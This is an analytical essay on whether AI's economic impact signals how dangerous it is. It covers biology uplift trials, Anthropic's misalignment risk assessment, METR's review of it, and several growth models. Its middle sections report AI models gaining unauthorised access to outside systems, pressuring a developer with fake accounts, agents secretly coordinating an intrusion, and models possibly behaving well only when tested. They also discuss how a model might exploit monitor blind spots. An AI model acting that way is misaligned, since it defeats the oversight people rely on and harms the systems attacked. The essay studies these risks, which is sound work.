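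Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

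So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from around 6.5% to 13%, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to show it convincingly. The result still counts against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about a small group that already has some training, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

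AI helped far more when novices worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models answered biology problems about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The two findings are compatible because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. Physical work therefore limits how much AI helps, as it does in much of the economy.

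Developers sound more worried than the laboratory trial would suggest. In October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to criticism of the company's safety record by writing that it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much its models help people with biological tasks. He added that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his full statement. A blocked attempt shows that some people want this kind of help, but not that they could have carried out an attack with it.

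Anthropic still rates the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as no higher than "low". But it became less confident about known weapons, as opposed to novel ones, after it discovered a gap in its own safeguards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic lost confidence because it had overestimated how well it was controlling its models, not because they had suddenly become better at biology. No measure of AI's usefulness to the economy would have revealed that mistake.

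Premise 3 is hard to judge for biology until somebody repeats the laboratory trial with current models and more participants. Ideally, the new trial would include people with a year or two of training, since they are more like the people who might attempt an attack.

### Why Anthropic changed its misalignment rating

The fullest public assessment of misalignment risk is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models that existed by 15 July. It rates catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". It also covers "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic intends to use only internally.

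The report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model might lead to catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, corrupting the data used to train later models, copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in governments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how Anthropic breaks down the risk from these pathways. For each kind of misalignment,

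risk = p × h × u,

where p is the probability that it occurs, h is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

Anthropic rates p high for known misalignment because it has seen examples, but rates h and u low. It thinks general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations, partly because a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough.

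Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. As evidence, Anthropic reports that its models do badly on tests of reasoning without writing out their thoughts and on tests of disguising what they are doing. If the claim is wrong, several numbers in the formula are wrong together. For example, if a model hides its intentions so well that both p and u are ten times higher than Anthropic believes, the risk is a hundred times higher.

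Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, and that the company's monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one alarm. But a model that has learned what the monitors miss could use the same gap every time, and a hundred attempts would be little more likely to expose it than one. A single successful attempt might also be enough to cause some disasters.

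Anthropic's own argument supported a "very low" risk rating, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cyber evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

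The four evaluations are weak evidence of hostile aims, because Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They are better evidence about how well Anthropic monitors its models. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic noticed the first three cases only when it searched old records after an OpenAI incident that ended in the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The first search also missed the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases that were similarly severe or worse. That is fairly reassuring about past incidents of this kind, but less so about how quickly Anthropic would notice a new one.

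Mowshowitz notes that the report also covers only harm that a model intends, so it leaves out careless code and honest mistakes. He thinks the trouble at OpenAI was mostly incidental damage, including damage to the process that trains its models. An AI can be dangerous without intending harm if it wrecks something important while single-mindedly pursuing a task.

### How much reassurance METR offers

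The independent evaluator METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

This is the best available support for the modest conclusion. People who had studied the evidence and had no obvious wish to play down the danger thought current AI probably could not yet cause this kind of catastrophe. They based that judgement on evidence about the models themselves rather than on productivity, so it stands even if premise 2 fails.

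But Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication.

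Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. If they behaved better because they knew, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Newer models have also not always behaved better. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

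Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks the whole field lacks good evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of how humans might lose control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those particular tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions.

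"Low" therefore rests on different evidence here than in a field with long records. An aircraft engineer who calls a failure unlikely can usually point to millions of flights. Anthropic and METR have to rely on tests that a sufficiently capable model could defeat, and on the judgement that no model is that capable yet. Among the limitations of its report, Anthropic lists the possibility that dangerous abilities "might change suddenly with scale". That possibility resembles Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything.

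The assessment is also out of date. It stops in mid-July, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came out, and it covers only Anthropic's models. In an earlier report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from models that speed up AI research, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

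### Influence campaigns

States already use AI to mislead people, with mixed success. On 8 October, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, October 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them.

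The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

AI made it cheaper to produce forgeries and articles, but the operators still had to get people to read and believe them. The Russian campaign apparently got further because it had an institution and real staff behind it. An official denial shows that a claim reached the government, but not how many people believed it. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and a more careful state could run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no AI company would see what it was doing.

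Neither campaign came close to the breakdown of public reasoning that Kokotajlo feared, although today's models already write fluent propaganda in many languages.

### Which dangers have outrun the economy?

AI's cyber ability has clearly grown faster than its economic impact. In the same year that economists struggled to find AI's effect in the productivity statistics, a model became able to break into a carefully secured network for the price of a cheap flight. The best AI was still failing most of the Remote Labor Index's projects in July, so a system does not have to be a good general worker to be a good attacker. Premise 3 is wrong about this ability, though it could still be right about a cyber catastrophe if causing one takes much more than breaking into networks.

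A misaligned AI would probably need to be more capable than current systems to take over, and METR's judgement supports premise 3 to that extent. But AI systems are gaining some of the missing abilities one at a time, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks for many hours without human help, which would be useful in a takeover. The next assessment will have to show that the models released since July still lack the other abilities, especially the ability to hide what they are doing.

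## How far must capabilities rise before AI transforms the economy?

The argument from limited impact assumes that AI must transform the economy before it becomes seriously dangerous. Even if that is true, it is reassuring only if the transformation is far away, and economists disagree widely about how far away it is. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year and a forecast of 2.8 by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, which is about forty times Acemoglu's figure.

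These economists disagree about how good AI will get, and they also make different assumptions about prices and adoption. Nobody has a unit that measures both what an AI can do and how much it adds to output, so researchers have tried to measure how far capabilities must rise in terms of tasks, computing power, error rates and how well AI systems work together.

### Large gains or double-digit growth?

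"Transforming the economy" can mean very different outcomes. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by

2^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 4.7% a year,

and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make it a hundred times as large. At 2% a year, roughly the recent American rate, an economy grows by about 35% in 15 years.

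Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2% a year for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% a year over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to prepare for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which they say "would already be massive". They point to a bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. That bet is safer than their claim, because a year of 12% growth would contradict the claim without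 losing the bet.

AI that raised annual growth from 2% to 5% would have large effects on jobs, wages and public finances within a decade. Growth above 10% would require far more than good AI, and economists who study AI usually reserve "explosive" for growth of about 30% a year or more. T, the level of capability that would transform the economy, is therefore much lower if "transform" means large gains than if it means double-digit or explosive growth.

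### Counting tasks

The most common method adds up the savings from AI task by task. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that a small cost saving in one task raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by that task's share of GDP. Acemoglu used this idea, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula with different numbers:

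TFP gain over ten years = E × P × S × W.

E is the share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could help with or take over. P is the share of those tasks for which using AI would be profitable. S is the average saving in labour costs when firms use AI, and W is labour's share of the value produced, adjusted for exposure to AI. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of numbers.

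| Input | Acemoglu's value | Aghion and Bunel's value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| P: profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| S: saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| W: labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. They come from fairly ordinary choices about which earlier research to trust. For E, Acemoglu's figure matches a study of whether language models could greatly shorten each task. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study of the abilities that jobs require, whose estimate of exposure was far higher.

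Both forecasts base P on research into computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. That research found that AI was worth its cost in 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing would get 22% cheaper each year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs fell by half every year, the share would reach about 80%.

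For S, Acemoglu averaged the gains in two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers improved by 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was too narrow. That was reasonable at the time, but programming has since become one of the things AI does best.

Using the whole range of published inputs, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a central estimate of 0.68. As a check, they calculated that AI would add about 1.3 points a year if it matched Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom around 2000. They expect the boost from automating ordinary production to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI.

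The formula is a poor guide to how far capabilities must rise, because its inputs mostly describe AI as researchers saw it in 2023. Acemoglu's small total estimates the effect AI would have if it stayed roughly as capable and as expensive as it was then. It does not rule out a large effect from much better AI.

The formula also cannot describe a transformation, because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. If every task were exposed to AI, AI were always profitable to use, and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a gain equal to labour's share, 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. But once AI takes over most of the steps in production, output depends on the remaining weak links and could rise many times over or hardly at all.

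*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but omits the most important ones, especially its effect on research. The essay suggests that simply making research rely more on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also left out the automation of research, but they said so and called their estimate a possible lower bound. They added that it might instead be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing that AI needs and could keep new rivals out.

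### Anthropic's three scenarios

A newer version of task accounting allows AI to improve over time. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. Their model has separate inputs for how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people do with AI, and how much more productive AI makes it.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
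|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario is a good example of highly impactful AI. Its 5.4% growth would beat the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom, 4.7% in 1999. Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, and even there, the 15.4% rate is for a single year during a rapid shift from human to AI work. The model stops in 2030, so it does not show whether growth would stay that high.

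Adoption accounts for much of the difference between today and the extreme scenario. The amount of work AI can affect rises 3.6-fold and the productivity gain rises 1.8-fold, but the share of that work people do with AI rises sixfold.

A rough calculation shows how far adoption alone could go. To a first approximation, the model's TFP gain is the product of the affected work, the share done with AI, the logarithm of the productivity gain, and labour's 60% share of income. For the substantial scenario this gives

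0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 3.2%.

Now suppose AI gets no better after mid-2026, but people use it every time they do a task it can already affect. With the substantial scenario's starting value for the productivity gain, the result is

0.14 × 1 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 2.9%.

Complete adoption is unrealistic, and some untried uses would probably bring smaller gains. Still, large economic gains may require little or no further rise in capability if firms have enough time to adopt AI.

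The 14% also partly reflects how people use AI. Korinek and colleagues took it from records of which work tasks people already do with Claude, so it misses tasks that AI could do but people rarely ask it to do. They call the figure conservative. Anyone who used the model to argue that AI's abilities are still limited would partly be mistaking low use for low ability, which is the mistake that weakens premise 2.

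The model gives another reason to doubt that premise. All three scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects so far are compatible both with a future in which AI never matters much and with the very beginning of the extreme scenario, so they are almost no help in telling these futures apart.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. The model leaves out robots, financial crises and catastrophic risks. In all three scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work. They regard this estimate as a probable lower bound, because the model also leaves out most of the feedback in which AI research produces better AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future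 look like?*, a guide for general readers, reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### Measuring the distance in computing power

The best-known attempt to measure this distance in technical terms is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson asked how much harder it would be to train an AI that could do every cognitive task than one that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Cognitive tasks include all work that people could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber working out why a pipe leaks.

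Davidson measured difficulty in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computing, it doubles the effective compute of every chip. For the largest training run,

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent.

His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Developers could get there with, for example, algorithms ten times as efficient, chips that provide ten times as much computing per dollar, and a hundred times as much spending. But he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

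The range is so wide because there is evidence for both a small gap and a large one. The chimpanzee comparison that Yudkowsky used suggests a small gap, since human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. But machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing everything. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's cognitive work with methods that are useless for the rest.

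The 20% starting point was a judgement too. Davidson thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for all of it, and 50% was too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then. He also required that AI could do the tasks "readily", meaning firms could profitably reorganise around it within a year if they made that a priority. He estimated that AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The milestone describes what AI could do, whether or not firms deploy it.

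The figure of 10,000 therefore doesn't measure the distance from today's AI to full automation. In 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. This reasoning is a version of premise 2 and has the same weakness. Revenue reflects what customers have already bought, not everything they could adopt within a year, which is what Davidson means by "readily". No standard test shows where the systems of December 2026 stand on his scale.

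Davidson's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Progress outran the assumptions behind the older model he had extended, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). With newer data on algorithms and computing, models of this kind put human-level AI at around 2030 instead of 2040. That revision changes the expected date but does not establish whether the gap is 10,000-fold.

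The framework also has deeper problems. It counts computing and algorithms but not training data, although a shortage of data on how people do a job may stop AI from learning it. It assumes smooth improvement. The gap also covers only the computing used in training, while recent models gain a lot from working longer on each problem.

Davidson's framework measures how far AI is from automation, and he was clear that it could not predict when AI would become superhuman at deception or persuasion. He separately guessed that there was about a 15% chance of AI being able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy outside AI research. He thought the opposite order much more likely, partly because companies train AI to be useful and try to prevent it from becoming dangerous. But a 15% chance is still far too high to rely on economic impact as a warning.

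### How much reliability matters

Progress can also affect usefulness very unevenly. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An AI that has a 95% chance of getting each step right completes only 36% of jobs correctly (0.95²⁰). At 99% it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. A test that marked each step separately would show the rise from 95% to 99% as a small improvement, although the AI would be completing more than twice as many jobs.

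An employer also has to pay for someone to find the mistakes. For example, a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences might pay a translator $60 an hour for 300 hours, or $18,000 per book. An AI translation costs almost nothing to produce, but checking it takes a person 100 hours, or $6,000, and redoing each wrong sentence costs another $3.60. If the firm publishes the AI translation unchecked, it loses $50 in future business for each wrong sentence.

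| Sentences the AI gets right | AI with a person checking | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 95% | $6,900 | $12,500 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 |
| 99.9% | $6,018 | $250 |

AI starts to save the firm money at about 33% accuracy. From there to about 97%, the firm saves the most by having a person check the AI's work, and its costs fall gradually as accuracy rises. At around 97.4%, it becomes cheaper to stop checking, and the human work on each book drops from about 108 hours to none.

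Before that point, employment might even rise, because publishers could decide to translate many more books if translation were cheaper. Afterwards the firm would need no translators, however many books it sold. Statistics collected while the AI was 96% accurate would show a useful tool with a moderate effect on jobs, and nobody could tell from them that a gain of two percentage points would eliminate those jobs.

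The threshold depends on the kind of work. The $50 figure is arbitrary. If each mistake cost $500, as it might in instructions for a medicine, the firm would keep its checkers until accuracy reached about 99.8%. Waymo's self-driving cars could complete demonstration routes in 2010, but the company saved nothing on drivers as long as somebody had to sit behind the wheel. It took about 15 years to make the cars reliable enough to remove that person.

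Real mistakes are rarely independent, which can make the simple formula badly wrong in either direction. If an AI either understands a job and gets every step right, or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, 95% accuracy per step means 95% of jobs succeed rather than 36%. An AI that repairs its own mistakes also does much better. If it repairs half of them, its accuracy per step rises from 95% to 97.5% and it finishes 60% of 20-step jobs. If it repairs nine out of ten, it finishes 90%.

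An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. An AI that misreads a client's request may do everything else perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Having a second copy of the same model check the work may not help much, because it is likely to misread the request in the same way. For the economy as a whole, better error correction may therefore matter more than better performance on any single step.

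### When AI systems work together

Most production takes place in organisations, where people divide the work and pass it to one another. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all at Google DeepMind, argue that AI's effect on the economy depends on two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at particular kinds of work, such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is the ability to work productively with others. Today's AI is very competent in many fields but still fairly poor at coordination, and they think this helps explain why rapid progress in AI has changed the economy so little.

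In their worked example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of splitting attention among them. As long as c is below 1, the cost eventually wins and output per worker starts to fall. The turning point comes when

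1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − c)/(1 + m),

so the best size for the firm is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

The best firm size does not depend on competence (L), because doubling L doubles output per worker at every size. Better coordination (higher c) makes larger firms worthwhile, and its effect grows sharply as c approaches 1.

| Coordination, c | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size (c = 0.75 counts as 1) |
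|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 1.42 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 1.96 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 2.09 |

Raising c from 0.75 to 0.90 increases the most productive firm size by about ten workers, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it by 140. Once c is 1 or higher, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single AI firm could take over a big enough market.

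Output changes much less abruptly than firm size. Raising c from 0.75 to 1 only about doubles output per worker. Above 1, output per worker has no ceiling, but at c = 1.05 a firm with a million AI workers would produce only about four times as much per worker as the best firm at 0.75. A sharp threshold in how firms are organised would therefore not necessarily cause explosive growth.

The example also shows why comparing AI with an average person can mislead. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because L penalises weak spots, each has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 on both would be more competent than either worker alone but less competent than the team.

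Jobs can disappear gradually or all at once. In one version of the example, AI's competence improves inside a firm that already mixes people and AI, and the number of human specialists falls steadily to zero. In another, AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. At about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at once. That sudden loss would be hard to foresee from employment figures.

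Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the output formula a little ad hoc. Nobody has measured c for a real AI system, so the model shows how a threshold could arise but not how near it is.

The limited evidence suggests that AI agents coordinate badly. In research from 2025, teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse, and groups without a coordinator multiplied early errors up to 17-fold. Those experiments used older models, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to teamwork between agents, and the rest to single agents working for longer.

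AI agents may be able to do serious damage before they can coordinate well enough to run a company. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software during a cybersecurity evaluation. They turned it into a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages, and organised a 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about their test and did not do their assigned work. An employer would agree, but for anyone worried about loss of control, it matters more that hundreds of agents acted together without permission.

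### What double-digit growth would require

Nothing in standard growth theory rules out growth above 10%. Normally, adding more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit disappears. More output pays for more machines, which produce still more output. Moll and Imas accept this reasoning but argue that double-digit growth would need five conditions to hold together:

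1. AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

Continued spending may be the hardest condition to meet because, as Baumol pointed out, spending shifts towards whatever technology does not make cheaper. With AI, that includes land and scarce materials, messy jobs that AI cannot fully take over, and services that people want from another person, such as therapy. Demand could also fall short if many people lost their wages to AI before they found other income.

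Double-digit growth requires all five conditions to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. The joint chance could therefore be considerably higher.

The conditions may also be stricter than necessary. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% while the stock of ideas grows by only about 2% a year, so in that model a brief burst of double-digit growth does not require explosive technological progress. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because very rapid gains in AI's abilities are built into the model. Anthropic itself thinks the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

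In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the research group Epoch AI is more open to the possibility of very fast growth. It used GATE, its own model of AI and the economy, and also tested a version with investor uncertainty and delays as workers change jobs. It came to think that explosive growth could happen in a wider range of circumstances than it had expected. It admits that no single model will capture every bottleneck, but warns that economists who keep adding bottlenecks may be forcing the model to give the answer they want. Those who leave bottlenecks out may be doing the same.

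Moll and Imas are more convincing about the next 10 to 15 years, because so much of the economy still depends on physical work, construction and human customers. But most of what they think would prevent double-digit growth would not prevent a catastrophe. For example, a shortage of land or strong demand for human therapists would not make it harder to carry out a cyberattack or design a pathogen.

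The condition about cyber incidents raises a further problem for premise 3. If AI-driven attacks were catastrophic, they could prevent the economic transformation that is supposed to come before any catastrophe.

### The missing link between ability and social change

Some of the disagreement would disappear if forecasters said more clearly what they were predicting. Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually forecast when AI will first have an ability, while economists usually forecast when it will measurably change society, so a computer scientist could correctly predict human-level AI by 2030 and an economist could correctly predict no major effect on jobs until 2045.

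Forecasts can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the evidence. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked when all human labour would be fully automated, their median answer was 2116. Both answers came from the same survey, so the 69-year gap cannot be due to differences in the AI that existed at the time. Some of it presumably reflects slow adoption, but much of it may reflect how the researchers understood the question.

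In their review, Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks "independent validation of influential models". Forecasters also have few past predictions to check against outcomes, and benchmarks often become too easy for AI within two years of their release. The review lists models of economic diffusion among the tools forecasters still need to build. Sarma and colleagues also warn against expecting AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, because AI spreads through software and might help people adopt it.

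Nobody yet has a validated model that can predict, from an AI's test results alone, which firms would adopt it, what they would stop paying people to do, and how much more they would produce. Until someone does, claims that AI is far from transforming the economy will depend heavily on assumptions about prices, adoption, demand and the need to check AI's work. We can learn little from those assumptions about how close AI is to being dangerous.

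## How fast could capabilities and their effects grow?

Anything that grows by a constant factor each year looks negligible until shortly before it becomes very large. This is a reason to doubt Premise 4, that the remaining rise in capability will be slow, or visible early enough that preparation can wait.

### AI's share of output in the last few years

Suppose people's total output stays at 1, AI's output triples every year, and the two are perfect substitutes, so total output is their sum. Four years before AI matches people, it produces 1/81, or about 1% of the total. A year later it produces 1/27, and total output has grown by about 2%, which could be mistaken for normal growth in a good year. Over the next four years, growth is 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100%.

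Total output almost doubles in the four years before AI catches up, so this curve is very close to Christiano's boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff. Yet in those four years AI goes from about 1% of output to half of it. The same change would take about two years if AI's output grew tenfold each year, and nearly eleven if it grew by 50% a year.

Perfect substitution is unrealistic, because much of the economy depends on work that AI can't yet do. Suppose instead that there are two equally large kinds of work, that output depends on both, and that AI can add only to the first. Let a be AI's output in the first kind compared with people's. Using the weak-link formula with amounts of work in place of speeds,

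total output = 2 / (1/(1 + a) + 1).

| AI's output over the year | Growth with perfect substitutes | Growth with a weak link |
|---|---|---|
| 1/81 to 1/27 | 2% | 1% |
| 1/27 to 1/9 | 7% | 3% |
| 1/9 to 1/3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1/3 to 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 to 9 | 150% | 14% |
| 9 to 27 | 180% | 6% |

With the weak link, growth peaks at 20% and then fades, and output can at most double. If everyone moved from the first kind of work to the second, output could rise to at most four times its original level, but retraining half the workforce would take years.

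AI improves equally fast in both columns. The weak link slows only the economic effect, which gives people less warning. If it takes growth of more than 5% to convince them that something unusual is happening, they see it two years before AI matches people in the first column, but only one year before in the second. A defender of premise 4 can therefore use weak links to argue that the economy will change slowly, but not that capabilities will.

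### What Anthropic's revenue can and cannot predict

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was a poor guide to its revenue a year later. It rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). In December 2025, Patel had put the AI labs' revenue four orders of magnitude below what human-level systems would earn. Anthropic alone now earns about $68 billion a year at its current rate, roughly three orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn.

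But quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters. Forecasts based on the same accounts vary enormously depending on which growth rate they assume will continue.

| Growth rate extended | Yearly revenue rate after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter, the latest rate | $320 billion | $6.9 trillion |
| Twelvefold a year, the past year's rate | $830 billion | $120 trillion |
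| 144% a quarter, the rate one quarter earlier | $2.4 trillion | $3,000 trillion |

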